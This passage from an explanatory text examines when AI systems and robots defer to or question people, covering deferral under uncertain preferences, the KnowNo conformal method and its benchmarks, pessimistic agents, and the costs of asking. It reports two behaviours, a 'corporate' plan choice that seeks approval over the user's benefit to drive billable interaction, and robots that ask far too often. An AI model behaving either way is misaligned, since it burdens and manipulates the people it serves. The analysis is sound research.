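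Deferring is less attractive if each message lowers the person's utility. A robot that is certain of her utilities then never defers, even to someone infallible, because the loss breaks the tie in the table. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected gain exceeds the loss. With an infallible person and $m = 0.1$, the gain from deferring is about 0.35 when $q = 1$ but less than 0.01 when $q = 0.1$, so a loss of 0.1 per message would stop the robot from asking only in the second case. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that someone who wants to keep her supervisory role shouldn't penalise the robot for messaging her.

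They also consider a person who answers "both" when two options are too close for her to tell apart. A robot that is certain loses by deferring to her when the gap between the options is below her threshold, but loses nothing when the gap is above it. So the general conclusion that deferring to a fallible person requires uncertainty is a little too strong for this case.

A person with competing aims may be perfectly rational, but she looks careless if the questionnaire forces her to choose between options she can't compare. A robot with a point estimate of her utility then never defers to her. If she can say that she can't compare the options, and the robot learns several utilities, deferring to her is never a dominated choice as long as she makes no errors. It isn't necessarily the best choice, because the payoffs are now lists of numbers that the robot often can't rank. Benavoli and colleagues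 accept that the robot may then remain undecided.

The deferral results do not depend on a credal set, since the robots in the simulations used precise Bayesian distributions. Benavoli and colleagues argue that researchers often confuse the question of whether to learn with precise probabilities with the question of whether the preferences being learned are precise. In their view, a robot can use ordinary Bayesian learning to discover that a person has gaps in her preferences. The deferral results are therefore evidence against systems that keep a single estimate, but they do not settle whether to use a credal set or a second-order distribution.

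The results also assume that the robot and the person agree about the facts. If she vetoes a medicine because she wrongly believes it is dangerous, her veto isn't evidence that she dislikes the plan's actual effects. Garber and colleagues showed that the guarantees of the off-switch game can fail when beliefs differ. Benavoli and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

### Robots that ask when several meanings remain

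Some robots already decide when to ask by counting the meanings they haven't ruled out. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If someone tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot should ask which bowl.

1. A language model lists four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
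2. The model treats the list as a multiple-choice question and gives each letter a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by conformal calibration on 400 example situations with known right answers.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose among them.

The fifth option lets the robot learn of a meaning the language model failed to list, because the person can name it if the robot asks. This depends on the model giving "not listed" enough probability to pass the threshold.

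If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses the wrong action only when the right one is missing from the set, so calibration limits its failure rate. In tasks with several steps, the steps are no longer exchangeable, because each action changes the situations that follow. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct step.

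The researchers tested two physical robots. One sorted toy food on a table according to a person's tastes, over several steps. The other worked in an office kitchen, where it fetched objects, put them away or threw them out. The table compares KnowNo with a simpler method, which adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a fixed threshold. The researchers adjusted that threshold so that both methods planned equally well.

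| Task and method | Tasks completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting food, simpler method | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting food, never asks | 38% | – |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, never asks | 51% | – |

Asking for help roughly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, but the robot asked in nearly every trial and still failed one time in four. The researchers chose a success target of 75% for that task, and a higher target would have required larger sets and more questions. A weaker language model also leads to more questions. In a test without the physical robot, the researchers replaced the model in the kitchen task with GPT-3.5. The plans still met the target for that task, but the share of cases that needed help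 rose from 67% to 86%.

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person answers every question correctly, as *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out. KnowNo does nothing to make the questions easy to answer. If the kitchen robot's users picked the wrong option one time in ten, the robot would complete about five percentage points fewer tasks.

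Counting possible meanings, as KnowNo does, also ignores the payoffs of each action. If two drinks would both please the user, asking which one to bring wastes her time, but a 5% chance that she means the metal bowl is enough reason to check before turning on the microwave. Ren and colleagues partly deal with the first case by allowing several acceptable answers, so that the set only needs to contain one of them. For the second, Lidard and colleagues proposed a version in 2024 that accounts for the risk of each action.

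Another successor, *LBAP* (2024), adds a feasibility check that lowers the probability of an action if the necessary objects aren't in the room or if the language model classifies the action as impossible or unsafe. This can remove options that would otherwise lead to a pointless question.

Later tests suggest that these methods often ask at the wrong times. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions, each paired with a clear version, and sorts them by what the robot should do. In 42% of the pairs the answer depends on the person's taste, such as which mug she wants, so the robot should always ask. In another 42.5% common sense supplies the answer, such as whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, so the robot should seldom ask. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, where an unnecessary question does less harm than a wrong guess.

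Ivanova and colleagues tested three conformal methods: KnowNo, the method from *LBAP*, and one that needs no access to the model's probabilities. All three did poorly. They concluded that a language model's probabilities for its answers are probably a bad measure of its uncertainty. They used four language models, the newest from 2024, so current models may do better. Conformal calibration can't fix bad probabilities by itself. It adjusts the threshold until the sets contain the right answer often enough, but if the probabilities don't distinguish questions of taste from questions of common sense, the robot will ask about both.

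### Pessimistic agents

A system that has no one to ask, or that must choose between asking and acting thousands of times, can follow the worst-case rule throughout training or operation. Researchers call a system that does this pessimistic.

In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described an idealised pessimistic agent. It has many models of how the world works and updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step it keeps the most probable models, enough to reach a chosen total probability, and picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. A higher total adds more models and makes the agent more cautious. It can also defer to a mentor, such as a human operator.

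Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. This is because, for any such event, some model fits everything the agent has seen and predicts disaster if the event occurs. As long as the agent keeps this model, it rates plans that risk the event poorly. They also proved that the agent defers to its mentor less and less often and eventually does at least about as well as the mentor.

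This is one of the few formal results that cover unknown unknowns, since the designers don't have to list the events they fear. But the agent's collection of models has to include the true model of the world, and no computer could carry out the full calculation. The guarantee also applies only to events without precedent, so it doesn't rule out a harmful mistake that the pessimistic agent's mentor makes regularly.

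Pessimistic reward optimisation applies the idea to learned preferences. Given a set of reward models that all fit the data, the developer trains the system to maximise

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} E\big[r(x, y) - r(x, y_0)\big],$$

where $y$ is the new system's reply to a request $x$, $y_0$ is the reply of the existing system and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward models. Taking the minimum over an ensemble, which reduced overoptimisation when a search covered thousands of replies, is a version of this. Subtracting the score of the existing reply gives all the models a common zero.

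Suppose three reward models give reply X leads of 2, 1.5 and −0.5 over the existing reply, and give reply Y leads of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. X has the higher average lead, 1.0 to 0.4. The pessimistic rule favours Y, because Y's lowest lead is 0.3 and X's is −0.5. Maximality rejects the existing reply, because every model scores Y above it, but doesn't decide between X and Y.

Pessimism doesn't protect against errors that all the models share, such as the ensembles' liking for lists.

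### What caution costs

A system that follows maximality or E-admissibility may be left with several options and no way to choose among them. Isaac Levi proposed applying a further test to the E-admissible options, such as comparing their worst cases. In the assistant example, this test would lead the assistant to ask. In the example with the vague reply, A and B would tie, and a coin toss would decide between them. An assistant that did nothing whenever its options were incomparable would be open to Elga's objection.

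The worst-case rule avoids indecision but uses only the lower end of each range. Suppose the chance that the user wants A is between 0.6 and 0.99. Acting on A is then worth between −0.2 and 0.97, and asking is worth −0.1 under the original assumption that it only hands the task back. The rule selects asking, which is better than acting by at most 0.1 and could be worse by more than 1. Someone who thinks that values near 0.6 are improbable has a good reason to object, but a credal set cannot represent some of its values as more probable than others.

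Asking too often also burdens the user, although people disagree about how much. Ivanova and colleagues cite a finding that clarifications make up about 4% of ordinary conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person instructs another. KnowNo's robots asked far more often, though in scenes that the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous. The user in the assistant example may not mind one interruption with a penalty of 0.1, but the fiftieth of the day will probably bother her more, and she may start answering without reading.

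One remedy is to limit how many questions a system may ask. *PACT* (2026) studies household robots that help the same person over a long period. It tests methods in which a language model decides whether to ask "What is your true intent?" The model is given the intentions the robot has inferred, a classifier's result for each one, and the number of questions already used from a daily allowance.

Developers may also have their own reasons to make a system ask more. Benavoli and colleagues compare several ways for a robot to choose which plan to propose. One, which they call "corporate", picks the plan the person is most likely to approve rather than the one expected to help that person most. Over repeated use, this leads to many messages, and they note that companies that charge by usage profit from frequent interaction.

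Asking a question can also change the answer, because people form some of their preferences while answering, as the beach experiment suggested. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites evidence that people view the same medical treatment more favourably when researchers describe it by its survival rate instead of its death rate. An assistant that asks "Would you like the thorough version?" may therefore create a taste for thoroughness. The payoffs in the assistant example don't include this effect.

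A more basic objection to maximality is that evidence can narrow the interval without affecting the decision. Suppose the stakes are equal, so that acting on A is better than acting on B whenever the chance of A is above 50%. Maximality permits both actions whether the interval is 1% to 99% or 45% to 65%. In either case, the assistant is in the same position as someone with a single probability of exactly 50%. Only the two ends of the interval affect the result, although the set was supposed to represent more than that.

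In the assistant example, after seven of ten answers favour A, maximality permits both acting on A and asking. If the developer collects one more answer from another person, the interval becomes 8/13 to 10/13 or 7/13 to 9/13. Both intervals contain the 0.63 threshold for acting on A, so the same two options remain either way, and by maximality the extra answer is worth nothing. A Bayesian who began with a uniform prior estimates the chance of A at 67% and would act on it. One more answer for B would lower her estimate to 62% and make her ask instead, so she expects to gain about 0.018 from collecting another answer.

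Enough further answers do change which options maximality permits. Two more in a row for A would rule out asking, and three in a row for B would rule out acting. The objection is therefore strongest when evidence arrives slowly and each item has a price, since a developer who evaluates the answers one at a time would stop before reaching either point. If she considers buying several at once, she can see that they might settle the matter. But to judge whether they are worth the price, she needs to know how probable each result is, which requires putting weights on the rates in her interval.
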